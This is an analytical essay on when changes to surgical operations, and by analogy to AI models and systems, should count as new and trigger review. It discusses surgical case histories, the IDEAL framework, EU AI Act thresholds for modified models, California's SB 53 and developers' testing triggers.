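Nobody can estimate from these cases how often a supposedly minor change does harm. Investigators examined TaTME, Bristol and Paterson because patients had already been harmed. Surgeons have presumably made thousands of harmless or useful modifications, such as using a finer thread, that nobody reported in the literature. Keyhole rectal surgery is on record as safe only because researchers chose to test it.

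The known failures also exclude any harm that nobody noticed. TaTME raised the estimated recurrence rate almost fivefold in a country with national cancer registries, yet the problem came to light only through a chance pattern of referrals. If the 12 recurrences had been spread evenly across the four main hospitals, each would have seen three in four years, few enough to put down to bad luck. With cervical cancer, almost three decades passed between the first keyhole operation and the publication of the trial's results. The harm was hard to see during that time, partly because most patients survived either way. A modification that raised deaths by a tenth would probably have gone unnoticed.

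The cases also do not all support the same conclusion about cause. Only the cervical trial provides randomised evidence that the changed operation, at least as those surgeons performed it, worsened results. In Norway the harm may have come largely from inexperience, and in Bristol the effects of a weak service are hard to separate from those of a difficult new group of patients. To estimate how often the "minor" label is wrong, researchers would have to list modifications before anyone knew their results and then follow all of them, or a random sample.

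## Should review depend on novelty or on risk?

A rule based on novelty would treat keyhole surgery for cervical cancer and for rectal cancer alike, although in the trials only the cervical cancer patients did worse than with open surgery. Several surgeons and ethicists therefore argue that review should depend on how risky a change is, or on how uncertain its risks are. Others think operations vary too much for either kind of rule to work.

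### If every operation is different

London uses the term "surgical exceptionalism" for this last view, that surgery is so unlike drug treatment that it deserves its lighter regulation. Drugs are uniform products, but operations are, in a phrase London quotes, "conceptual plans that require execution". Each patient's anatomy is different, and surgeons' skills change as they practise.

The strong version of exceptionalism holds that every operation is a unique response to a unique problem, so all surgery is innovation and nobody can separate the standard from the new. The moderate version makes the practical claim that imposing rules written for drugs on surgery would harm patients by causing delays and discouraging improvements, because those rules need a sharp boundary between standard treatment and innovation, which surgery lacks. This version seems the most persuasive because it doesn't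 require every operation to be unique. The weak version limits the same claim to conditions for which existing treatments are doubtful or absent.

London replies with what he calls the dilemma of dynamism. Exceptionalists want to protect constant change because they believe it produces better operations. To know that it does, surgeons have to compare the current version of an operation with an earlier one, and the two have to be similar enough to compare meaningfully. If operations vary too much for that, nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement, and there is no reason to protect the variation. If surgeons can make the comparison, operations are regular enough to evaluate, and there is no longer a case for treating surgery differently.

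The dilemma is a serious problem for the strong version but less of one for the moderate version, since a surgeon might learn from informal comparisons even where a formal trial would be impractical. London accepts that this leaves a practical dispute about which methods of evaluation are both reliable and feasible. He also suspects that informal methods produce some of the variety exceptionalists point to. A surgeon who judges a change by a few patients can easily mistake luck for an effect, and successes are more likely to be published. Small differences in technique then look important, which encourages other surgeons to invent more of them.

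### When are two operations the same?

To compare operations fairly, surgeons need to know which ones are alike. London first groups operations into genera by their target endpoints, meaning what the surgeon is directly trying to bring about. Three operations for breast cancer belong to different genera because each aims to remove different tissue. A radical mastectomy removes the breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes, while a modified radical mastectomy removes the breast and often the nodes in the armpit. A lumpectomy removes only the tumour and a border of normal tissue.

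The steps taken to reach those endpoints define the species. Removing tissue through one long cut and removing the same tissue by keyhole surgery are two species of one genus. By this account, Paterson's "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" belonged to a different genus from the operation his patients had agreed to, because he meant to leave tissue behind.

Surgeons can divide any step further, down to the choice of thread, which was the bowel surgeon's problem with the Macquarie checklist. To limit this, London counts a difference only if it is likely to affect the operation's "net therapeutic advantage", which covers its effects on the disease, the symptoms and the patient's ability to function, less its side effects. He also includes how reliably other competent teams can perform the operation, so a change that works well for its inventor but is hard for others to copy could count as a real difference.

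London says that a switch from transparent gloves to blue ones doesn't count as a relevant difference unless somebody can show that the colour affects an outcome. Birchley and colleagues describe a similar change that might matter: staff could fail to recognise an instrument if its colour changed. The two examples are compatible because London's test is whether a change affects an outcome, however small the change is. A new colour could do so for an instrument that staff have to pick out from a tray, which they don't have to do with the surgeon's gloves.

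Switching from open to keyhole surgery clearly meets the test for a new procedure. Surgeons expected it to bring less pain and a faster recovery, and that is enough, whatever they believed about the cancer returning. The same reasoning applies to any change a surgeon makes for the patient's benefit. If she expects new stitches to leak less, she already believes they affect the outcome, so she can't consistently call them too trivial to count.

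How finely to distinguish operations still depends on what surgeons believe about causes. London cites the view that the choice of technique often makes no difference in hernia repair, so surgeons could treat a family of repairs as one operation. They might have to specify each step of a more delicate procedure. These beliefs can be wrong, which London sees as a reason to investigate the causes directly.

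### The case for novelty

According to London, people who ask whether an operation is new usually want to know whether it is any good. Standard practice reassures them because they assume somebody has checked it, and a new practice worries them because probably nobody has. If the standard operation was never properly tested either, its familiarity is no evidence that it works.

Novelty is still an attractive trigger for review, mainly because nobody has to forecast anything. A hospital can check its records to see whether it has offered an operation before, and a surgeon's confidence cannot change the answer. A novelty rule also covers unforeseen harms, because the committee sees every new operation, even when no one can name a particular danger.

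An operation stops being new long before anyone knows how safe it is. The table compares a simple first-use rule, London's test, and the question of whether the risk profile is uncertain.

| Case | First use? | Could the change affect net benefit? | Is the risk profile uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon switches to gloves of another colour | Strictly, yes | No | No |
| The first patient has the new stitch pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
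| The tenth patient has the new stitch pattern | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital starts offering an operation that is standard elsewhere | Yes, in that hospital | Yes, if the team is inexperienced | Not for the operation, but yes for this team |
| New evidence casts doubt on an old operation | No | Nothing has changed | Yes |

The first-use rule works poorly in three of the five cases. It requires review for the gloves but not for the tenth patient or the old operation. A better definition of novelty could exclude the gloves, but the other two cases are harder to fix without asking what anyone knows about the results.

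### Dropping the word "innovation"

Birchley and colleagues proposed dropping "innovation" from regulation because they found that people use the word for too many purposes. Some definitions depend on the surgeon's intentions or character, which don't make a patient any safer. They would instead have reviewers ask how much anyone knows in advance about a procedure's safety and efficacy. Reviewers would assess how far its differences from existing procedures create a new risk profile, how far its familiar components make that profile predictable, and what risks might come from combining them.

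Ives, Birchley and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding behind 'innovation'*, add that the word "innovation" makes a procedure sound beneficial as well as new. A surgeon can truthfully call an operation innovative and let the patient infer, perhaps wrongly, that it is better. They keep the word "new" but define it by how little is known about a procedure. A procedure is completely new if too little has been reported to assess its safety and how well it works, and somewhat new if this applies to at least one component or modification. How new a procedure is depends on where and how surgeons use it, so an operation with a long record in adults could still be fairly new in newborns.

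Ives and colleagues suggest that oversight should depend on both novelty and risk. Under their proposal, a completely new, high-risk procedure might need registration, formal approval and formal evaluation, much as research does. For a partly new, low-risk procedure, registration and a report of the results might be enough. They acknowledge that this regulatory system still has to be developed. A completely new procedure that appears low-risk will be one of the hardest cases, because many harmful procedures probably looked that way at first.

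Blazeby and Benger (2025), in *The Future of Surgery*, made a similar proposal to practising surgeons through the bulletin of the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Moura (2025) summarises it in *Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation*. Entirely new procedures are rare, and most innovation consists of small changes to techniques, devices or the choice of patients, any of which can alter the risks. Blazeby and Benger therefore recommend a structured risk assessment for any change in surgical practice. The result would guide what the surgeon tells the patient, what records the team keeps and how much oversight the change gets. They also want surgeons to notify the hospital before performing a new or modified procedure, and they want a national database of the procedures hospitals have approved.

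Blazeby co-wrote all three proposals, so they are better seen as one developing position than as three groups independently reaching the same conclusion.

### Can anyone judge the risk beforehand?

Basing review on risk is difficult because risk is hardest to judge for the changes that matter most. Many of the first surgeons to offer keyhole surgery for cervical cancer would presumably have said it was safer than open surgery if a hospital had asked them. Birchley and colleagues report that some writers think nobody can know the risks of an innovation in advance, and that decades may pass before they are clear, while others think reviewers can estimate them from similar, established procedures. But such comparisons can mislead, as experience with mesh in hernia repair did for vaginal mesh.

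Reviewers would do better to ask which outcomes nobody has measured yet. In 1989 they could not have known that the cancer would return more often after keyhole surgery, but they could easily have established that there were no results on survival. If a form had only one entry for overall risk, that entry might have been "low". If it had a space for the evidence on each serious outcome, the space next to survival would have been blank, which would have been a good reason to collect the data. Birchley and colleagues, and Ives and colleagues, are most convincing on this point, because they mostly ask how uncertain the risk is and not just how high.

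Listing outcomes works only if somebody thinks of the right ones and the evidence is good enough. By the time the cervical trial began, a surgeon filling in the form could have cited studies of patients' records that were falsely reassuring. The surgeon who wants to make the change is also a poor choice of assessor. Blazeby, in *Patient safety and surgical innovation*, warns that surgeons' optimism leads them to play down uncertainties and "unknown unknowns" when they talk to patients. The same optimism could affect what they write on a form.

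A risk rule also leaves open the question of which changes to assess. Taken literally, "any alteration" includes the blue gloves and every cut that a surgeon lengthens for a large patient. If surgeons may leave out trivial alterations, they are again deciding by themselves what is minor, before anyone has assessed the risk. A surgeon who doesn't notice that her technique has changed won't request a risk assessment.

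Reviewers could instead look for features that tend to go with risk. *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation*, a study of Australian doctors, places each innovation on four scales and bases oversight on its position. Innovations that are accidental or major, or that make care more complicated, are more likely to be high-risk. Some of these features are easier to recognise than the probability of harm is to estimate, but "major" is as vague here as in hospital policies.

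Advance review also can't cover accidental innovations. If a surgeon improvises during an operation, the hospital can only review it afterwards, for example in an audit or a meeting about deaths and complications. London thinks a surgeon may have a duty to improvise when an unforeseen problem arises and no standard solution is available. That argument doesn't extend to using the improvised technique on later patients, when there is time to consider alternatives.

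### Treating innovation as research

Lotz (2013), in *Surgical innovation as sui generis surgical research*, also starts from the problem of spontaneity. Successful leaps in technique often happen with little planning, so there is no protocol to review, and surgeons can plausibly deny that they were doing research. Lotz would still classify innovation in technique, including failed attempts, as research, but of a special kind (*sui generis* means "of its own kind"). The main aim is to make surgeons share what they learn. Lotz suggests an online registry and cites aviation's anonymous incident reporting as a useful model.

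The proposal suits the way new techniques often arise. A surgeon could not avoid the duty to report by saying she had never planned a study. London supports part of this reasoning. In his view, research carries special duties because the interests of today's patient can conflict with the aim of learning something for future patients, not because somebody has written a protocol. A surgeon who informally tries out a change faces the same conflict.

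Lotz discusses a rival view from Bortolotti and Heinrichs, who would reserve the term "research" for activities aimed mainly at knowledge but require ethical review of anything that puts patients at risk. If regulators adopted that view, whether a procedure counted as research would matter much less. Lotz replies that surgical innovation is a prime example of an activity that combines treatment with research.

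But Lotz's proposal still needs a way to identify innovation. Lotz says an innovation must depart significantly from standard practice, admits that "significant" is hard to define, and leaves the definition to others. A surgeon who thinks her new stitches are a routine variation would have no more reason to report them than she has now.

### Studying an operation while it changes

London suggests comparing a surgeon's options by how well each serves the patient and how much others can learn from it. Informal experiments often do badly on both measures, and most have an alternative that does better on one and no worse on the other. For example, the bowel surgeon could use the same new stitches but record every leak in a planned series, so that her colleagues would learn much more from the same operation.

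The IDEAL framework turns this idea into a sequence of studies. It addresses a timing problem that Lotz attributes to Buxton. Researchers can assess a technique while few surgeons use it, but the technique may not be finished. Once many surgeons have adopted it, a proper evaluation is rarely feasible. Under IDEAL, evaluation begins early, and the technique may change during the evaluation.

The table summarises the stages in the IDEAL Collaboration's *2019 Update of the IDEAL Framework*. A stage before these covers work on simulators, animals and cadavers.

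| Stage | State of the procedure | Main source of evidence | Research ethics approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | Just invented, used in fewer than ten patients | Structured case reports | For selected planned procedures |
| 2a. Development | Still changing, used by a few surgeons | A series that includes every patient | Required |
| 2b. Exploration | Stable, with agreed variants | A study across several centres, or a pilot trial | Required |
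| 3. Assessment | Stable | Usually a randomised trial | Required |
| 4. Long-term study | Stable, used by all suitable surgeons | Registries and routine data | Not listed |

Modifications matter most in stage 2a. The surgeon reports all her cases in order and explains when and why she changed the operation or the choice of patients. She also graphs the main outcomes so readers can look for a shift after each change. The stage ends when other surgeons could copy the procedure and nobody intends to make further major modifications. If the bowel surgeon had made her eight changes during this stage, they would all appear on one chart, starting with the original operation.

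This avoids having to decide whether each change is new enough for review, because the whole period of change is under study. It also weakens the exceptionalists' argument that surgery develops too quickly to evaluate. London similarly recommends large patient databases and "tracker trials", which follow a technique through a period of rapid change. Predictions from a heart-disease database at Duke agreed well with the results of three major trials of bypass surgery. London cautions that databases work best when effects are large and researchers understand what else influences patients' outcomes. The studies that favoured keyhole surgery for cervical cancer suggest that results can mislead when these conditions aren't met.

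Surgeons apply the framework unevenly. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 studies and protocols that cited IDEAL and named it in the title or abstract. It found 425 modifications in 76 of these, between one and 19 in each. Two-thirds were changes to the procedure, and the rest concerned devices or the choice of patients. IDEAL expects techniques to change during stage 2a, but 14 of the 44 publications that covered that stage reported no modifications. Some of those techniques may have stayed the same.

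Only 24 of the 104 publications presented modifications in a table, graph or other visual form, and only two described any as "major" or "minor". None defined the terms it used for a modification, which included "refinements", "adjustments" and "fine-tune". Some stated only that the intervention "needed to be refined", which doesn't help other surgeons avoid repeating a mistake. These teams had chosen to follow IDEAL, so reporting elsewhere is probably worse. *Concise stakeholder-informed tool for reporting modifications to innovative surgical procedures and devices* presents SMART, a checklist meant to make such reports more consistent. It also notes that development is often cyclical, so a procedure may not move neatly from one stage to the next.

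IDEAL has two gaps that matter for incremental drift. The framework applies to a surgeon only if somebody recognises that her technique is under development. The procedure is also supposed to be stable after stage 2a, so the framework is less useful when a surgeon spends eight years gradually changing an operation that passed its trial long ago.

### What would wider review cost?

Assessing every alteration would take hospitals time, but Birchley and colleagues give no figures to support their warning that committees would be overwhelmed.

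Evidence on delay is also thin. The Clinical Services Journal's *Finding a faster pathway for surgical innovations* describes a Royal College of Surgeons report that found NHS patients may be missing out because new techniques spread too slowly. The report looked at what had helped and hindered the adoption of five mainstream procedures, so it is evidence about slow adoption in general, and we can't tell from it how much of the delay, if any, comes from committees.

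The number of modifications gives a rough idea of how much work reviewing them could create. In Olivier and colleagues' review, the publications that reported modifications averaged between five and six each. The five hospital committees that Blazeby and colleagues followed considered 22 procedures without national guidance in a year, or between four and five per hospital. One developing operation could therefore give such a committee as many items to review as it now gets in a year from all procedures without national guidance. The comparison is loose, because the studies covered different lengths of time and some of the modifications were only proposals. Established operations presumably change less often, but there are far more of them.

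The staff time needed for review depends on how each change is handled. Suppose a hospital's surgeons make 200 deliberate changes a year. If each took two minutes to register, the total would be less than seven hours. If each went to a half-hour hearing in front of ten people, the total would be 1,000 hours. Under the graded responses that Ives and colleagues suggest, most changes would need little more than registration, provided that reviewers could correctly identify the low-risk ones.

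The evidence on too little oversight is better, at least in one field. *Navigating uncharted territory in surgical innovation* reviewed non-standard operations for severe obesity. According to its authors' summary on BJS Academy, more than 10,000 patients had new kinds of intestinal bypass outside a transparent research framework. The median time from the first operation in a person to a published paper was five years. Researchers had registered only 11% of the studies in advance, and only 14% had results for five years or more. For years, then, a surgeon would have found very little published evidence on whether one of these bypasses was safe. These figures don't show that the operations were harmful, or that a committee would have made the surgeons publish sooner.

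## When do laws and developers treat a changed AI model as a new release?

AI rules use versions of the novelty and risk tests that surgeons and ethicists debate. For general-purpose models, the European Union (EU) measures how much computing power a company used to make the change, which is roughly a test of novelty. For systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, the EU considers whether the change affects the system's purpose or its compliance with safety requirements, which is closer to a test of risk. California's legislators used the phrase "substantially modified" without defining it, and developers have their own criteria. The same change can therefore count as a new release under one rule but not another, and who made the change sometimes matters more than what it does.

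The EU's AI Act deals separately with models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it often combines a model with instructions, tools and filters. Many of the obligations fall on the provider. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Asking whether a change creates something new often means asking whether someone has become a provider.

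### One third of the original computing power

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes the model is among the most advanced and carries "systemic risk", so its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission calls the amount of computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but developers can estimate that amount fairly easily.

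Under the Act, a company can create a new model by modifying somebody else's, but the Act does not specify when a modification has this effect. The Commission considers the company a provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

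That threshold is very high. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of data. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion words. A company that retrained the whole model would need about 5 trillion words to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 50 million words, or about 500 long books, would take a hundred-thousandth as much computing power. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

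The Commission argues that such a large modification probably changes the model enough that regulators and other companies need to know about it. It also thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect on systemic risk. These are good reasons to treat large modifications as new, but they do not show that small ones are harmless, because small fine-tunes can also change a model's behaviour considerably.

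The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative, and the Commission says it will always have to consider individual cases. A fine-tune that used little compute but greatly altered a model's capabilities could presumably meet the broader test. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark, so few companies are likely to consider that test. Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

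If a company modifying a model neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power went into the original, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For example, if a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and kept this secret, the threshold for a customer who couldn't estimate the figure would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ instead of 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is fifty times lower. A developer's secrecy can therefore make its customers count as providers after a smaller modification, though an ordinary fine-tune would not reach even the lower threshold.

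A company that passes the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks.

The Commission published these guidelines in July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates them to 2026 but gives the same threshold of 10²³ and mentions no change to the rule on modifiers.

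### The original developer's later versions

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that built the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the result of that company's later changes as "never a new model". The Commission defined "model" broadly because it found it hard to separate one model from the next when developers shrink models, merge them and train one on the output of another. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. Whatever the provider does to it afterwards "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

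Suppose a developer completes one pre-training run and then releases eight improved versions over two years, each under its own name. Under the guidelines, all eight are the same model, even if the eighth behaves very differently from the first or the developer used more than a third of the original computing power on one of the updates. But if the developer does a new pre-training run, the result is a new model, even if it is sold under the old name.

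This approach treats the same work differently depending on who does it. An outside company that made the largest of those updates would become the provider of a modified model. The distinction makes some sense, because the original developer already has obligations for the model and the outside company has none until it becomes a provider. But it can be hard to tell which of them made the change when a developer lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

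After each update, the original developer must still keep the model's documentation current. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also assess the risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle". As written, this second duty resembles stage 2a of the IDEAL framework, which also covers a whole period of change. But it applies only to models with systemic risk, and its effect depends largely on which decisions the developer considers key.

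The guidelines also require a developer whose planned training falls below 10²⁵ operations to keep monitoring the total, including its own later changes, throughout the model's lifecycle. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. A series of small updates can therefore move a model into the stricter category, even though none of them makes it a new model.

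The lifecycle rule may also affect deadlines. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models must already comply. A 2026 update to an older model presumably gets the 2027 deadline, since the Commission does not regard the update as a new model.

### A change of risk or purpose

The Act has another test for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets requirements such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The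 provider must then assess the modified system again as a new system.

The baseline is the initial assessment rather than the previous version, which should make gradual drift easier to catch. NICE similarly uses the established procedure as its baseline. But the definition refers to "a change", so a provider could assess several small changes separately and conclude that none affected compliance.

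Under the Act's definition, a change counts if compliance "is affected", but under *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, reproduced by the European Commission, a change counts if it "may affect" compliance. Like the difference between NICE's wording and one hospital's, this difference matters most to somebody who thinks a change is probably harmless.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several invented cases. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave it support or input for this series. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates.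 Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them all. Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify.

| Change to the recruitment system | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | It affects more people, but has the same functions and data |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
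| Staff alter the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | They use settings that the vendor provided, but the risks may change |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have planned for this in the initial assessment |

In the last of these changes, the newer version is the same model under the Commission's guidelines if it comes from the same pre-training run, but the recruitment system that contains it may still be a new system.

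Another of CERRE's cases involves a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate in suggesting an anaesthetic dose, and the third uses it to adjust how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds. The first vendor then updates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned for the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the second and third systems now receive scores that may fall outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and the ward alarm may perform worse even though it hasn't changed.

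The stitches and the drain interacted in the same way. But here the change was an improvement and the parts belong to different companies, so perhaps nobody has to check the combination.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026. CERRE recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, along with a list of where risky changes occur. Its own list includes fine-tuning, new tools, weaker filters, changes to human oversight, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. CERRE also points to draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which gives companies narrower questions than whether a change is substantial. Companies ask whether a software update opens new routes of attack or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful, which an engineer could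 answer.

### Changes planned in advance

Because a substantial modification has to be unforeseen, a provider can avoid many reassessments by planning ahead. Under Recital 128, automatic changes in the performance of a system that keeps learning during use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the conformity assessment. It is as if the bowel surgeon could have a range of stitch patterns reviewed once and then use any of them. US regulators have a comparable arrangement for medical software.

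The exemption rewards providers for planning changes in advance, but its value depends on how specific the plan is. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A hiring company that tested its system with three sizes of training set and set a limit on errors for each demographic group would have done much of a reviewer's work. If another company wrote only that it would "update the model periodically to improve performance", almost any later change would look planned. CERRE's answer is that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so the assessment must set limits.

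### Systems already on the market

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

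The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same type for years without a conformity assessment. This gives vendors a reason to avoid changing an old design, perhaps even when a major update would make it safer.

One of the Omnibus's explanatory notes extends the exemption for as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then says that a "significant change" ends it. Small changes seem to be allowed, since the article itself ends the exemption only after a significant one. A note in the original AI Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". This is of limited help, because a substantial modification is one that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and these older systems may never have had such an assessment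 and have no agreed baseline.

### When a test becomes a release

It can also be unclear whether a release has happened. Developers often put unfinished versions on public websites where people compare models, or offer them to selected customers. They may also use the new version to answer some users of an existing product, to see which version people prefer.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". Providers of high-risk systems can use a regulated route for such tests. CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models, so developers' obligations for trial versions depend largely on whether regulators consider these trials part of development. Developers would have to meet the full obligations even for versions they might discard a week later if every trial version counted as a release, but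 a blanket exemption would let them give a changed model to many users and call it a test.

### Liability for a changed product

The Commission's guidelines on computing power do not apply to liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective products, including software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer.

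If product-safety law already sets a threshold for a substantial modification, the Directive uses it. Otherwise, a substantial modification must meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. A fine-tune that used very little computing power could meet both conditions.

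The Directive also treats the original developer differently than the lifecycle rule does. If a defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it was first sold, so it makes little difference to the person harmed whether the update counted as a new model.

### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53, an AI law in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

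The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report, and each developer chooses its own definition. This is still better than leaving the term unexplained, as most hospital policies on major modifications did, because outsiders can at least compare a developer's definition with its conduct.

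New York's lawmakers based the final version of their RAISE Act largely on California's law. Both laws place their obligations on developers that spend enormous sums training models, so they have little effect on an ordinary company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

### Developers' own triggers

Before these laws, the main developers had written policies on when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The early versions set numerical thresholds, mostly based on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

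| Early policy | When to test again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | After each twofold increase in effective compute, or a major breakthrough in methods |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After each sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning |

Time-based triggers can catch incremental drift. A developer could make dozens of small improvements, none of them worth testing alone, and would still have to test the model after a set period. In 2024 Anthropic changed its time-based trigger to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, and kept the fourfold figure. It has since replaced that policy as well.

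Later policies relied more on judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model that the company planned to release, as well as smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. It also covered changes in how people could use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if they meant that OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a further assessment of later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

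OpenAI's condition about use is one of the few rules that treat a new deployment setting as a possible reason to reassess an unchanged model. Its condition about updates is weaker than it looks because of the word "unexpectedly". If a developer sets out to make a model much better at programming and succeeds, the increase is significant but expected, so the condition may not apply.

### The dispute over GPT-4.1

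OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers. It presented the model as a clear improvement on its predecessor, GPT-4o, particularly at programming. But it did not publish a system card, the safety testing report it usually released with its major models. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was "not a frontier model".

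Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main way of describing what testing it had done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. In May, when the model became available in ChatGPT, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller reason for not publishing a system card. He said GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, an OpenAI model released in April with a system card. OpenAI also opened a web page with safety test results for several of its models.

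The two sides used different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the most capable model it had released, which is a reasonable way to decide whether a model could help somebody do something newly dangerous. A software company about to replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would have wanted those two compared. A model can be less capable than o3 and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the model it replaces, and a system card would normally have included that kind of result.

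No law required a system card when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, and the current rules might not make clear whether it would count as a new release. In the EU, that would depend on whether GPT-4.1 came from a new pre-training run, which can't be determined from its name. In California, it would depend first on whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and then, if OpenAI had built it from an existing model, on what "substantially modified" means.

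### Two changes put through the tests

Suppose a security company fine-tunes a general-purpose chat model on 50 million words so that it answers more questions about breaking into computers, then sells it to businesses that want to test their own defences. Suppose also that an employer connects the unmodified original model to its recruitment records and writes a system prompt telling it to rank applicants. The table shows how the rules would apply to each company, ignoring when each rule takes effect.

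| Test | The security company's fine-tune | The employer's new deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| EU: one third of the computing power | Not new | Not new, because there was no training |
| EU: change of purpose to a high-risk use | Probably not new | New, and the employer becomes the provider |
| EU: product liability | New if it raises the risk in a way that the developer had not foreseen | Possibly new, because the purpose has changed |
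| California: "substantially modified" | Not covered | Not covered |

The fine-tune changes what the model will help people do, but only liability law is likely to treat it as new, and only if someone suffers a kind of harm that the Directive covers. Unlike the fine-tune, the recruitment system needs a conformity assessment even though its model is unmodified, because ranking people for jobs is a listed high-risk use and helping to break into computers generally isn't.

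The answers change again if the original developer does the same work. In the EU, its fine-tune would be part of the same model's lifecycle, but if it launched the recruitment tool as a product, it would also be the provider of a high-risk system. In California, the fine-tune might require a report if the model was large enough and the change was "substantial". Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, it would need a new assessment if capabilities rose unexpectedly or the old safeguards report no longer applied.

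Even the employer's case is less certain than it appears in the table. If the employer starts using the tool before 2 December 2027, it can probably continue without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. The employer also may not have changed the tool's purpose. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. The chatbot's developer might then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

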